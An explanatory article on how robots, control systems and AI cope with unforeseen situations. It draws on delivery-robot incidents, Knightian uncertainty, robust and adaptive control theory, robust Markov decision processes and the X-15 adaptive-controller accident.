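# How AI systems cope with unforeseen situations, and why the aim has been to return to baseline

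## What makes a situation unforeseen

An unforeseen situation is one that an engineered system encounters in operation but that its designers did not anticipate and, if the system learned from data, its training did not cover. Control engineers, roboticists and AI researchers have worked for decades on machines that keep working in such situations. Some give the machine enough margin that it does not need to react. Others let it retune itself while running, make a new plan, hand over to a person, or learn how the world has changed. They have usually measured success by how closely the machine returns to its earlier performance, or baseline.

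### A robot and a pane of glass

On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics food delivery robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter in Chicago. The robot has several cameras and three internal sensors, layered so that if one misses an obstacle, another should detect it. All three failed at once, the company's chief executive said in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suspects the light was the cause. Dirt and snow make shelter glass visible in winter, and a rainstorm can wash it clear. Kumar calls such events edge cases, meaning things that developers and their simulators have not yet modelled.

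Serve must have expected its robots to encounter glass, but the design relied on the sensors not all failing together. Suppose each sensor misses one obstacle in a hundred. If the misses are independent, all three sensors miss the same obstacle once in a million times. If a single condition, such as clean glass under a grey sky, causes all three to miss, the figure is closer to one in a hundred. These rates are invented, but a layered design depends on joint failures being much rarer than single ones. Afterwards Serve changed the software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters.

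A stranger case occurred in September 2022, outside a Los Angeles high school that police had cordoned off. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Delivery robot goes through crime scene* describes a delivery robot that paused at the police tape, then drove on past the officers when a person filming the scene lifted the tape. A remote operator may have been involved. But any system that represents only the things that block its path would treat the pavement under the lifted tape as open, because it has no way to represent that entry is forbidden.

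### Risk, uncertainty and events nobody listed

The standard distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from economics, in Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). A situation involves *risk* when someone knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires. An insurer cannot predict which house will burn, but can predict the total losses over enough houses. A situation involves *uncertainty* when it is too close to unique for anyone to form such a group. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can estimate the odds of success and how reliable that estimate is, but has no similar cases to check either estimate against. Knight also held that the difference is one of degree, since nothing in experience is absolutely unique.

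For machines it helps to split the field in three.

The first part is measurable risk. In January 2026 a robot from another delivery company, Coco Robotics, stalled on railway tracks in Miami for about 15 minutes until a train destroyed it. The company blamed a "rare hardware failure", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026). A firm whose robots have covered more than a million miles can count its hardware failures, calculate a failure rate, and use it to decide where a robot may cross a railway.

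Other events are of a known type but unknown size. When a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo already had a procedure for dead traffic lights. Its cars would treat the junction as a four-way stop and occasionally request confirmation before moving. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo acknowledges there that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to the congestion. Torres (2025) describes cars stopped mid-ride with their hazard lights flashing. The procedure had worked in smaller outages, but Waymo had planned for individual requests and not for so many at once. This is the same kind of mistake as assuming that three sensors will fail separately.

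The last part consists of events of a type that nobody listed, so there was no estimate of their size to get wrong. Knight hardly deals with these, remarking only as an afterthought that some occurrences are so revolutionary that failing to expect them can scarcely be called an error of judgment. Today people usually call them unknown unknowns. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning's standard mathematics leaves them out.

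The economist Milton Friedman, whom Lehman and colleagues quote, thought the distinction invalid because we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. His argument is reasonable for the factory owner, and perhaps for Waymo, but much weaker for an event that nobody has conceived. A designer can reserve, say, 2% for "anything else", and that number may help in deciding how much margin to leave, but not in deciding what the machine should do when such an event happens.

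### Closed worlds and open ones

Computer scientists have also studied how to treat what a list leaves out. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) described two ways to answer a question from a store of facts. Under the *open-world assumption*, the system asserts only what it can prove. Under the *closed-world assumption*, it also treats a basic statement as false if it finds no proof of it. A railway timetable shows why the second rule is useful. If the timetable lists no 3:15 to Leeds, travellers conclude that there is no such train, so the timetable does not need to list the trains that do not run. The inference is sound as long as the timetable is complete.

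AI researchers now use the two terms more broadly. A closed world is a setting whose possible objects, events and rules someone has listed in advance, and an open world is one where no such list exists. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, describes a set of nested spaces. The outermost, presumably without bounds, holds everything that could happen. Inside it is what the designers know about, then what the system's features can represent, and then what the task requires. The designers know about bus shelters with clean glass, but the robot can't represent them. If a driverless car was designed before the Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel, existed, its designers would not have known about the board and the car could not have represented it.

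Narrow systems tend to represent only their task. Dietterich's example is a program that identifies insects collected from streams, so that biologists can judge what pollutants are in the water. Entomologists collected about 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the trained classifier got roughly 90% right. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and field samples also contain leaves and trash. The classifier gives all of these one of its 54 labels. In 2011 the team estimated that the system had an error rate of about 20% in telling unfamiliar kinds from familiar ones, and Dietterich says the classifier was not usable until someone solved that problem.

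Very large models trained on as much data as their makers can find have narrowed one of these gaps. Dietterich suggests that they can represent nearly everything people know, though the knowledge may be unreliable. They still can't represent what nobody knew.

### Why the list never ends

A longer list cannot fully solve the problem. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, explained why in *Circumscription*, a paper from around 1980. One example is the rule that a person with a rowing boat can cross a river. The boat must not leak, and it needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Someone can always add another condition, even the absence of sea monsters, and a rule that included them all would be nearly useless because nobody could finish checking it. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

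The proposed solution, circumscription, lets a program assume that no obstacle exists unless its facts imply one. If the program later learns that the boat leaks, it withdraws its conclusion that the crossing will succeed. Ordinary logic does not allow this, because a new premise never invalidates an earlier conclusion. People and programs alike have to assume a closed world of some kind to act at all, so the assumption is not mere carelessness. But the program withdraws its conclusion only if it receives the news in a form it can represent, so it will still conclude that the crossing will succeed if its language cannot describe the leak.

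Expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules, made this a practical problem in the 1970s and 1980s. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not detect when they had reached their limits. His main example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis. It asked questions, matched the answers against rules that each paired a pattern with an action, and recommended antibiotics. Within its scope, it scored better than practising physicians and as well as specialists who worked under the same conditions.

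MYCIN's world contained bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals or death. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing more. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before then, because cholera kills through diarrhoea and MYCIN had no advice on treating that. It failed differently with Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished. When given an unfamiliar bacterium, it printed "unrecognized response". That is unhelpful, but a physician who reads it knows to look elsewhere, whereas the cholera recommendation looks like a good answer. McCarthy supposed that a competent physician would catch the mistake, and to that extent the system relied on its user's common sense.

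### New to whom?

Whether a situation is novel depends on the system that meets it. MYCIN failed with cholera even though it was one of the best-known diseases in medicine. A University of Southern California researcher, writing in The Conversation, defines a situation as novel for an agent if it challenges the agent's model of the outside world. The researcher's team altered a digital Monopoly game so that players who pass Go pay a wealth tax instead of collecting $200. A program that spends all its money on property can run out of cash before it finds the right balance, while one that happens to hoard cash might hardly be affected.

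*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports the same from a large set of trials. Some agents with no mechanism for handling novelty performed no worse after a change, because their way of playing did not depend on the detail that had changed. Holder and colleagues also found no clear way to measure in advance how hard a change would be, because the difficulty depended so much on the agent. The Chicago shelter fits this finding. One of Kumar's students is developing an ultrasonic sensor for robots, and sound does not pass through glass, so a robot with one could detect even the cleanest pane as a wall.

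It also matters whether the system adapts by itself or people adapt it. Holder and colleagues reserve the term "open-world AI" for agents that detect a change, characterise it (work out what it is) and accommodate it (alter their behaviour to suit) by themselves, quickly and with little experience. Serve's robots did not meet that standard with bus shelters, because the company's engineers made the adaptation and sent it out as an update.

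### One curve, four words

The same change can ruin one system and leave another unaffected, so a score after the change means little without the same system's score before it. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of its tasks until a change cuts its success rate to 30%, and the rate then climbs steadily to 85% over the next forty tasks. The system completes about 23 of those forty tasks, when it would otherwise have completed 36. The change therefore causes about 13 extra failures, even though the final success rate is only five percentage points below the baseline. Another system could reach the same 85% within five tasks and have far fewer extra failures.

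The common terms describe different shapes of this curve:

| | Before | Just after | Forty tasks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| Resilient | 90% | 30% | 85% |
| Antifragile | 90% | 30% | 95% |
| None of these | 90% | 30% | 30% |

*Robustness* means maintaining performance as conditions vary, without having to change. *Resilience* means losing performance and then recovering it. *Antifragility*, a term coined by the writer Nassim Taleb, means ending up better because of the shock. This is hard to show, since the system might also have reached 95% after forty more tasks of ordinary practice. The only way to tell is to compare it with an identical system that did not experience the shock.

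*Adaptation* has no row because it is a cause and the table shows only effects. It is a change in the system's model, plan or behaviour in response to a change in the world. A curve can rise without adaptation. When power returned in San Francisco, the traffic lights came back on, and any car that had been stuck at a dark junction would then have driven normally without having learned anything. Authors also use these terms loosely. Holder and colleagues use "robust" both for agents whose performance never drops and for agents whose performance drops and recovers, while Dietterich borrows from the safety researcher David Woods a sense of "resilient" that means being ready to adapt before anything has happened.

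The delivery robot can respond to an unforeseen situation in several ways. It can *withstand* the change if its designers chose speeds and safety margins that work across a wide range of surfaces, loads and weather. It can *adjust* by retuning its motor control as it runs when the wheels begin to slip. It can *replan* when roadworks close the pavement, finding another route to the same destination. It can *detect* that its camera images look unlike anything in its training, and rely less on its own conclusions. It can *stop*, or call a remote operator, when it has no behaviour it can rely on. And it can *learn* what has changed, so that the next shelter with clean glass is no longer new to it.

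## Designing in advance for a range of disturbances

In robust control, a branch of engineering, designers calculate how much margin a machine needs to withstand a range of changes and prove that the margin is enough. They begin with a *nominal model*, the best single description of the machine and its surroundings. They then define an *uncertainty set* around that model, which is the range of models and disturbances the machine has to withstand. Finally, they find one fixed controller and prove that it works for every member of the set.

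*Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) illustrates the task with the Keck telescope in Hawaii. Its 10-metre mirror consists of 36 hexagonal segments, and actuators behind the segments have to keep them aligned. They have to do this while the temperature changes during the night, gusts of wind push on the structure, and gravity pulls on the mirror from a new direction whenever the telescope turns. The equations for the segments and actuators are also never exact.

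### One setting for many surfaces

Suppose a delivery robot has drifted x centimetres from the middle of the pavement. At each step its controller orders a correction of g times x, and the wheels deliver k times what the controller orders. The new error is

x′ = x − g·k·x = (1 − g·k)·x

The engineers choose g once. They cannot choose k, which depends on the load, the tyres and the ground, but they believe it lies between 0.5 and 2, an interval called the uncertainty set. With g = 0.5, each step reduces the error to 0.75 of its size if k = 0.5, and to zero if k = 2. Every other k in the set gives a result between these two, so each step leaves at most 0.75 of the error, and eight steps leave at most about a tenth.

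The guarantee still holds if k changes, for instance when the robot rolls from dry paving onto wet leaves, because each step still leaves at most 0.75 of the previous error. It also limits the error caused by outside pushes. If gusts add at most 1 cm of error at every step, the error eventually settles within 4 cm, because at 4 cm the controller removes at least a quarter of the error, or 1 cm, which is the most the wind can add.

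Robust design covers some unforeseen situations, because the set limits the size of the effect on k, whatever the cause. If chewing gum on a wheel lowers k to 0.6, the guarantee holds even though no designer thought of chewing gum.

If k is actually 5, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5. The robot overshoots to the other side of the pavement and ends up 1.5 times as far from the middle as before. After six steps, an error of 1 cm has grown to more than 11 cm.

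### Optimal controllers with no margin

Control engineers did not always state their uncertainty sets. A leading method of the 1960s and 1970s, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, assumed that the model was right and found the controller that kept the combined total of error and effort lowest on average. It combined a rule for choosing corrections with a Kalman filter, which estimates the machine's condition from noisy measurements. Michael Safonov and Michael Athans had proved that the rule by itself, given perfect measurements, tolerates sizeable errors in the model. John Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) showed that this tolerance is no longer guaranteed when the rule relies on the filter's estimates.

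The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one measurement. Let m be the true strength of the actuator as a multiple of its strength in the model, so that m = 1 if the model is right. The system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0, where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The designer chooses q, the weight on errors, and σ, the assumed strength of the noise. When both equal 1, an actuator 6% stronger than modelled makes the optimal system unstable. When both equal 100, an actuator less than 1% stronger is enough, and larger values reduce the margin towards zero. Engineers often raised q and σ hoping to make a design less sensitive, but in this example that makes it more sensitive. An optimal controller is therefore not guaranteed any margin, and designers have to check each one separately, although Doyle did not show that every LQG controller is fragile.

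### The worst frequency

One general tool for checking is the *small-gain condition*. It treats the difference between the model and the real machine as an extra component in the control loop. A signal leaves this component, travels through the rest of the system and comes back. If the whole round trip makes the signal smaller at every frequency, each pass returns less than the one before and the disturbance dies out. Doyle and colleagues write the condition as

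|W(ω)·T(ω)| < 1 at every frequency ω

where W is how wrong the model may be at that frequency, as a fraction, and T is how strongly the rest of the loop returns the signal. They prove that the test is exact for this kind of set: if it fails, the set contains at least one model that makes the system unstable.

In the robot example, the range for k extends 60% to either side of its midpoint, 1.25. The rest of the loop never amplifies the signal, so the round trip multiplies it by at most 0.6 and the design passes. The same test would allow an error of just under 100%, which covers any k between 0 and 2.5. But the robot recovers for any k between 0 and 4. The test misses the values above 2.5 because it uses a range that is symmetrical around 1.25, and a symmetrical range that reached 4 would also include negative values, for which corrections push the robot the wrong way. Engineers call this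 gap *conservatism*. Doyle and colleagues accept it because a simple set allows much stronger theorems than an accurate but awkward one.

Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, turned worst-case thinking into a method for designing controllers. LQG-type methods assume that the designer knows the disturbance's spectrum, or how its energy is spread over frequencies. Zames observed that designers often know only a set of possible disturbances. An audio engineer, for example, may expect a narrow band of noise somewhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz without knowing where. An average over the whole range is then a poor guide, so the designer should minimise the greatest amplification at any frequency, called the H-infinity norm. H-infinity design searches for the controller with the lowest peak, after weighting each frequency by how much it matters.

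Zames also proved that uncertainty about the machine reduces what feedback can achieve. Doyle and colleagues explain why using S, the fraction of a disturbance that remains after control. At every frequency, S + T = 1. Where the model is poor, the small-gain condition requires a small T, so S is close to 1 and the feedback removes almost none of the disturbance.

### Playing against nature

AI researchers have applied the same idea to machines that make a series of decisions. The standard model is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), Nilim and El Ghaoui point out that the best policy may be very sensitive to those probabilities, and that engineers' estimates are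 often far from accurate.

A *robust* Markov decision process replaces each estimate with a set of plausible probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes it as a game: the designer chooses a policy, and then an opponent, "Nature", chooses the probabilities in the set that hurt that policy most. The value V of a state s satisfies a max-min version of the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning ahead:

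V(s) = max over actions a [ min over p in P(s, a) of the expected value of r(s, a, s′) + λ·V(s′) ]

P(s, a) is the set of plausible probabilities for state s and action a, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and λ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The ordinary equation uses a single p instead of taking the minimum over this set.

Suppose a robot can take a short route or a long one. The short route earns 10 points if the robot gets through and loses 30 if it gets stuck, while the long route always earns 6. The robot's operators estimate a 5% chance of getting stuck on the short route, but their data are consistent with anything from 1% to 20%. At 5%, the short route earns 8 points on average, so an ordinary planner takes it. At 20%, it earns 2 on average, so the robust planner takes the long route.

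*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proved that the max-min equation gives the right answer if the sets of possible probabilities are *rectangular*, meaning that the probabilities chosen for one state and action do not restrict the choices elsewhere or later. Iyengar builds the sets from data, as confidence regions around the observed frequencies, so a designer can make them large enough to contain the true probabilities with, say, 95% confidence. The calculation is hardly slower than ordinary planning.

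Rectangularity can be too pessimistic, however, because it lets Nature choose again at every step. In an example from Grand-Clément that amounts to two buttons, one always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the machine does not know which is which. The best policy without memory presses a button at random each time and wins half the rewards. A policy with memory presses one at random, looks at the result, and presses the rewarding one from then on. With a discount of 10% per step, it collects about 4.3 points, compared with 2.4 for the policy without memory. Memory helps only because the buttons stay the same, and it would be useless if Nature could swap them before every press. Adaptive control, which retunes a controller during operation, uses this kind of information from earlier results.

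### The price of caution

If the 5% estimate in the route example was correct, the robust planner gave up 2 points out of 8 for protection it did not need. Iyengar measured this loss on randomly generated problems in which a program decides when to stop a process and collect a reward. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one when the estimated probabilities were correct. Under the worst probabilities in the set, it earned more than 2.5 times as much. Iyengar attributes these results to the two policies differing in only a few critical states, but describes the experiments as preliminary.

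The performance lost by planning for the worst case depends heavily on the shape of the set. In a shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui warn against giving every probability its own interval, because such sets can describe statistical error badly and lead to very conservative policies. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) goes further and rejects worst-case analysis as overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. The paper instead proposes maximising average performance over the set. But an average needs a weight for each member of the set, and someone like Knight's manufacturer, with no similar cases to consult, has little basis for choosing the weights.

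A recent experiment suggests that caution need not reduce performance much. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, trained simulated drones to carry a load on a flexible cable along a set path. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Their method, RAPO, makes training harder in two ways. It shifts each prediction of what happens next towards bad outcomes, within a fixed limit, and it trains more often in the simulated worlds where the current policy does worst. During training the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. In the test the load weighed 0.5 kg, the cable was 1 m long, and the random forces and torques were up to twice as strong as in training.

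| Method | Tracking error in the training range | Tracking error outside it | Crashes outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard method | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| EPOpt, which trains on the worst cases | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

EPOpt's caution gives it a larger error on ordinary flights, while RAPO's error there is almost unaffected. RAPO also does better outside the range, though it needs more computation per training step. The tracking errors exclude flights that crashed, which makes PPO look better than it is. Kim and Sreenath say the crash rates are based on 20 flights (although 16% of 20 is not a whole number), and a drone that crashes one time in ten would complete 20 flights without a crash about 12% of the time. The test also only enlarged quantities that had varied in training, so it can't show how RAPO would cope with, say, a cable caught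 on a branch.

### Pushing down on a waterbed

Feedback has another cost, which no amount of extra training data removes. Hendrik Bode described it in 1945 in a book on electronic amplifiers. Doyle and colleagues state the modern version, in which S is again the fraction of a disturbance that remains after control:

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (the sum of the growth rates of the loop's unstable modes), over all frequencies ω from zero upwards

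The logarithm is negative where the controller shrinks a disturbance and positive where it amplifies one. If neither the machine nor the controller is unstable by itself, the right-hand side is zero, so a controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. If the machine is unstable, like a stick balanced on a palm, the right-hand side is positive, so the controller amplifies more than it suppresses overall.

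The delivery robot, with k = 1 and g = 0.5, shows why. If a sloping pavement would hold the robot 3 cm off its line, the controller eventually removes the whole error. But if bumps would alternately put it 3 cm to the left and 3 cm to the right, switching at every step, each correction arrives one step late, when the robot is already on the other side, and adds to the new error. The error settles at 4 cm, compared with 3 cm without a controller. With g = 1, the robot corrects a steady error faster, but the alternating bumps produce an error of 6 cm.

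The formula applies only to linear systems whose equations stay the same over time and whose loop response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies. Doyle and colleagues give a simple system that does not meet the second condition, where stronger feedback can suppress disturbances over any chosen band without amplifying them at any frequency. Even when the formula applies, the amplification could in principle be spread too thinly over very high frequencies to notice. But real controllers can act only up to some frequency, and with that limit, strong suppression in one band forces a peak in amplification in another. Control engineers compare this to a waterbed, which rises in one place when someone presses on another.

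Changing the hardware can help more than changing the controller. Doyle and colleagues suggest balancing sticks by hand as an experiment. Long sticks are easier to balance than short ones because they fall more slowly. A person who can easily balance a stick while looking at its top cannot balance it while looking only at its bottom, however skilled they are.

### Robust yet fragile

Doyle later made a much broader claim with the physicist Jean Carlson. They argued that tuning a system to common disturbances, whether by design or evolution, makes it unusually sensitive to unexpected ones, and they called such systems "robust yet fragile". One of their models is a forest whose owner cuts firebreaks where sparks usually land. The forest yields plenty of timber and most fires stay small, but a spark in an unusual place can burn a very large area.

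The delivery robot shows the same pattern, since engineers who choose the best g for the range of k they have listed give up protection beyond it. For k between 0.5 and 2, g = 0.8 shrinks the error to at most 0.6 of its size at each step, while g = 0.5 guarantees only 0.75. But with g = 0.8 the robot becomes unstable once k exceeds 2.5, while with g = 0.5 it stays stable until k reaches 4. If k turns out to be 3, the error halves at each step with g = 0.5 and grows by 40% with g = 0.8.

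Outside linear control the argument is weaker. Bode's integral is a theorem that lets an engineer calculate, before building anything, which disturbances a controller will amplify. Those disturbances may be familiar, unlike the spark in the wrong place. A learned policy such as RAPO is not a linear controller, so the formula does not apply to it directly, and in Kim and Sreenath's test RAPO gained a great deal outside the training range while losing a millimetre inside it. A defender of the general claim could answer that RAPO is weak against some disturbance that nobody tried. That may be true, but the same could be said of any system that passes any test, which makes the claim hard to refute. Designers can also sometimes avoid the trade-off by adding information. An ultrasonic sensor, for example, would not make the delivery robot any worse at detecting ordinary walls, though it costs money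 and is one more part that can fail.

"Robust yet fragile" is therefore a good warning about designs optimised closely against a list of expected disturbances, but it does not establish that every gain in robustness brings an equal loss elsewhere.

### Outside the set

The obvious way to cover a missed value of k is to enlarge the set. If the engineers extend theirs to run from 0.5 to 5, the best choice is g ≈ 0.36, and each step reduces the error to at most 0.82 of its previous size. In the slowest case, the robot then needs twelve steps to cut an error to a tenth, up from five with the best g for the original set. This slower correction may be acceptable. But enlarging the set doesn't work if it must also cover a technician reversing the motor connections, which makes k negative. Any g that shrinks the error for positive k makes it grow for negative k, so no fixed g works for a set that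 contains both.

Engineers also can't make the set large enough to be certain. Doyle and colleagues say that a model should ideally cover everything the real system could ever do, but that this is obviously impossible, so some "leap of faith" always remains. The robot guarantee covers k up to 2. It gives no information about k = 3, where the robot happens to recover, or k = 5, where it does not. The controller doesn't distinguish these cases either. At k = 5 it keeps ordering a correction of half the measured error, while the error grows from 1 cm to 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.4.

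## Adjusting the controller during operation

A machine that changes its own settings while it runs can cope with either normal or reversed wiring, whereas no fixed setting works for both. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed an early example, the homeostat, in March 1948.

Ashby started from the fact that an animal survives only while certain quantities, such as its body temperature, stay within limits. He called these *essential variables*. In the homeostat they were the angles of four magnets, each free to swing on top of its own unit. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its magnet's angle, and the currents a unit received turned its own magnet. The strength and direction of these connections determined whether the magnets settled in the centre or swung away.

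When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a stepping switch changed some of the connections to values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept moving until a setting brought the magnet back. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations.

In one test Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the magnet ran past its limit. The first new setting happened to work. After another reversal, three settings failed before the fourth worked. Ashby also joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of until the machine was finished. The homeostat became unstable, then reached a setting that worked with the fibre in place. When Ashby removed the fibre, it became unstable again.

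Ashby compared the homeostat with an ordinary autopilot whose connections to the ailerons, the flaps that roll an aircraft, are reversed. The autopilot would increase every roll until the aircraft was lost, while a homeostat would keep changing its connections until the rolling stopped. But the homeostat picks new settings at random, so if one setting in a hundred works, it needs about a hundred tries on average. Each failure pushes an essential variable to its limit, which is harmless for the homeostat's magnets but could destroy an aircraft on the first failed try.

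### Working out k from one error

A controller can find a good setting much faster if it uses the size of the error. The delivery robot's error follows x′ = (1 − g·k)·x, and with g = 0.5 and k = 5 one step takes it from 1 cm to −1.5 cm. The controller has both measurements and its own g, so if nothing else moved the robot, it can solve for k:

k = (1 − x′/x) / g = (1 + 1.5) / 0.5 = 5

It then sets g = 1/k = 0.2, and the next step removes the whole error. The same calculation works when the motors are reversed (k = −1). The error grows from 1 cm to 1.5 cm, so the formula gives k = −1, and setting g = −1 removes the error.

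Noise makes the estimate of k less reliable. Suppose a gust can add up to 1 cm in either direction. After an error of 1 cm, the estimate may be wrong by up to 2, so a robot with k = 1 could calculate anything from −1 to 3. An estimate of −1 would make it steer the wrong way and double its error. After an error of 10 cm, the same gust changes the estimate by at most 0.2.

An adaptive controller learns most about a machine when it controls it badly, because good control leaves little variation to learn from. Engineers sometimes add deliberate variation to the commands, called *persistent excitation*, to keep the controller's estimates accurate. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, credits Feldbaum (1965) with formulating the general problem as *dual control*, in which each action both controls the machine and provides information about it.

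### Following a reference model

*Model-reference adaptive control*, which engineers first developed for aircraft, makes many small corrections instead of one large one. Its *reference model* is a simulated aircraft that responds to the pilot exactly as the designers want. The *tracking error* is the difference between the real response and the simulated one, and an *update law* changes the controller's settings to reduce it. For a single variable, such as roll rate, and a single setting, the law is

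dθ/dt = −γ · s · e · x

The symbols mean the following:

- θ is the gain, the number by which the controller multiplies x when it calculates its command, and dθ/dt is how fast θ changes.
- γ is a positive number, chosen by the designers, that sets the speed of adaptation.
- x is the measured roll rate.
- e is the tracking error, x − x_ref, where x_ref is the roll rate of the reference model.
- s is +1 or −1, depending on which way the control surface turns the aircraft.

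Suppose s is +1 and the aircraft rolls at 12 degrees per second when the reference model rolls at 10. Then e is 2 and e·x is positive, so θ falls and the controller commands less roll. When the two rates match, e is zero and θ stops changing.

Adaptation can itself make an aircraft unstable, so engineers looked for laws that they could prove safe. Butchart and Shackcloth took the first such approach in 1966, using a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that behaves like stored energy. For the law above it is

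V = e²/2 + |b|·(θ − θ\*)²/(2γ)

where b is how strongly the control surface turns the aircraft, and θ\* is the unknown gain that would make the aircraft match the reference model exactly. When engineers calculate how V changes over time, the terms containing θ\* cancel, and V falls whenever e is not zero. Neither the error nor the gain can then run away. But V can stop falling while θ still differs from θ\*, so the aircraft may behave correctly even though the controller has not identified what changed.

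The proof assumes that the equations have the right form, with only their numerical values unknown, and that s is correct. If a technician reverses the wiring, this law moves the gain the wrong way, whereas the much cruder homeostat could have recovered.

### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968 and reached 354,200 feet, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to have much effect. One of the three aircraft, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. It compared the aircraft's rotation with a reference model. It raised its gain until the control system began to oscillate slightly, then kept the gain just low enough to hold the oscillation below a set level. This method of adjusting the gain had no stability proof.

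NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) found that automatically adjusting the controller's gain gave pilots nearly the same response in essentially all aerodynamic flight conditions, without designers needing to know the aerodynamics accurately. Pilots generally didn't notice when electronic components failed, partly because the gain adjusted to compensate. But pilot commands and stray signals sometimes lowered the gain at bad moments, and the gain sometimes rose too high, which caused growing oscillations.

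On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when X-15-3 broke up. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and the loss of two dampers, and the aircraft drifted sideways, while ground control kept telling him he was in good shape. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed, and 17 seconds later the aircraft started to break up.

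Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from the MH-96's oscillations destroyed the aircraft, although the controller did not start the accident. The procedure required Adams to disengage it when he took manual control, but the evidence suggests he forgot. Barshi and colleagues also blame the untested experimental equipment, and think the flight could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. As of 2014, this was the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014).

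*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) simulated the flight with a reconstructed MH-96 and with a modern model-reference controller. The simulations represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spinning dive. With the modern controller, it completed the planned flight about as well as it did without the fault, although the control surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits.

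Dydek and colleagues' simulation does not support their conclusion that modern controllers would have made every X-15 flight safe. An 80% loss of control effectiveness is only one guess at what the disturbance did, and the simulated aircraft never came out of its spin, whereas the real one did. The new controller's equations also included a term for exactly this kind of fault. The result is good evidence that adaptive control can handle such a loss when it happens suddenly, but the real flight also involved misleading instruments and a pilot under extreme workload.

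### When adaptation causes the instability

By the end of the 1970s, engineers had proved that the main types of adaptive controller were stable under ideal conditions. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed how a small departure from those conditions could lead to instability. In its example, the designer models a machine as a simple lag, which stays stable however strong the feedback is. The model leaves out some of the real machine's fast internal motion, which a flexible structure might have. At about 2.6 cycles per second, the real machine's response arrives half a cycle late, so corrections at that frequency push the wrong way. The machine becomes unstable once the feedback gain exceeds about 17.

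Nothing in the update law keeps the gain below 17. If the target is zero, x_ref is zero and e equals x, so the law becomes

dθ/dt = −γ · s · x²

A square is never negative, so θ can only move towards stronger feedback. In the ideal case x shrinks to zero and θ settles. But a steady vibration, or a sensor that always reads slightly high, keeps the measured x away from zero. The gain then climbs until it passes 17 and the machine starts to shake. Some commanded motions can cause the same instability without any disturbance. The paper caused years of argument, and when a journal published the work of Rohrs and colleagues in 1985, it added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

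Engineers responded by restricting adaptation. One repair pauses it when the error is small enough to be noise. Another constantly pulls the gain back towards a default value. A third, *projection*, stops the gain at a boundary the designers have chosen. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that projection keeps a system with one controlled variable bounded for any reference command. The proof covers the fast motion in Rohrs's example. The error may still be large, because bounded means only that the signals cannot grow without limit.

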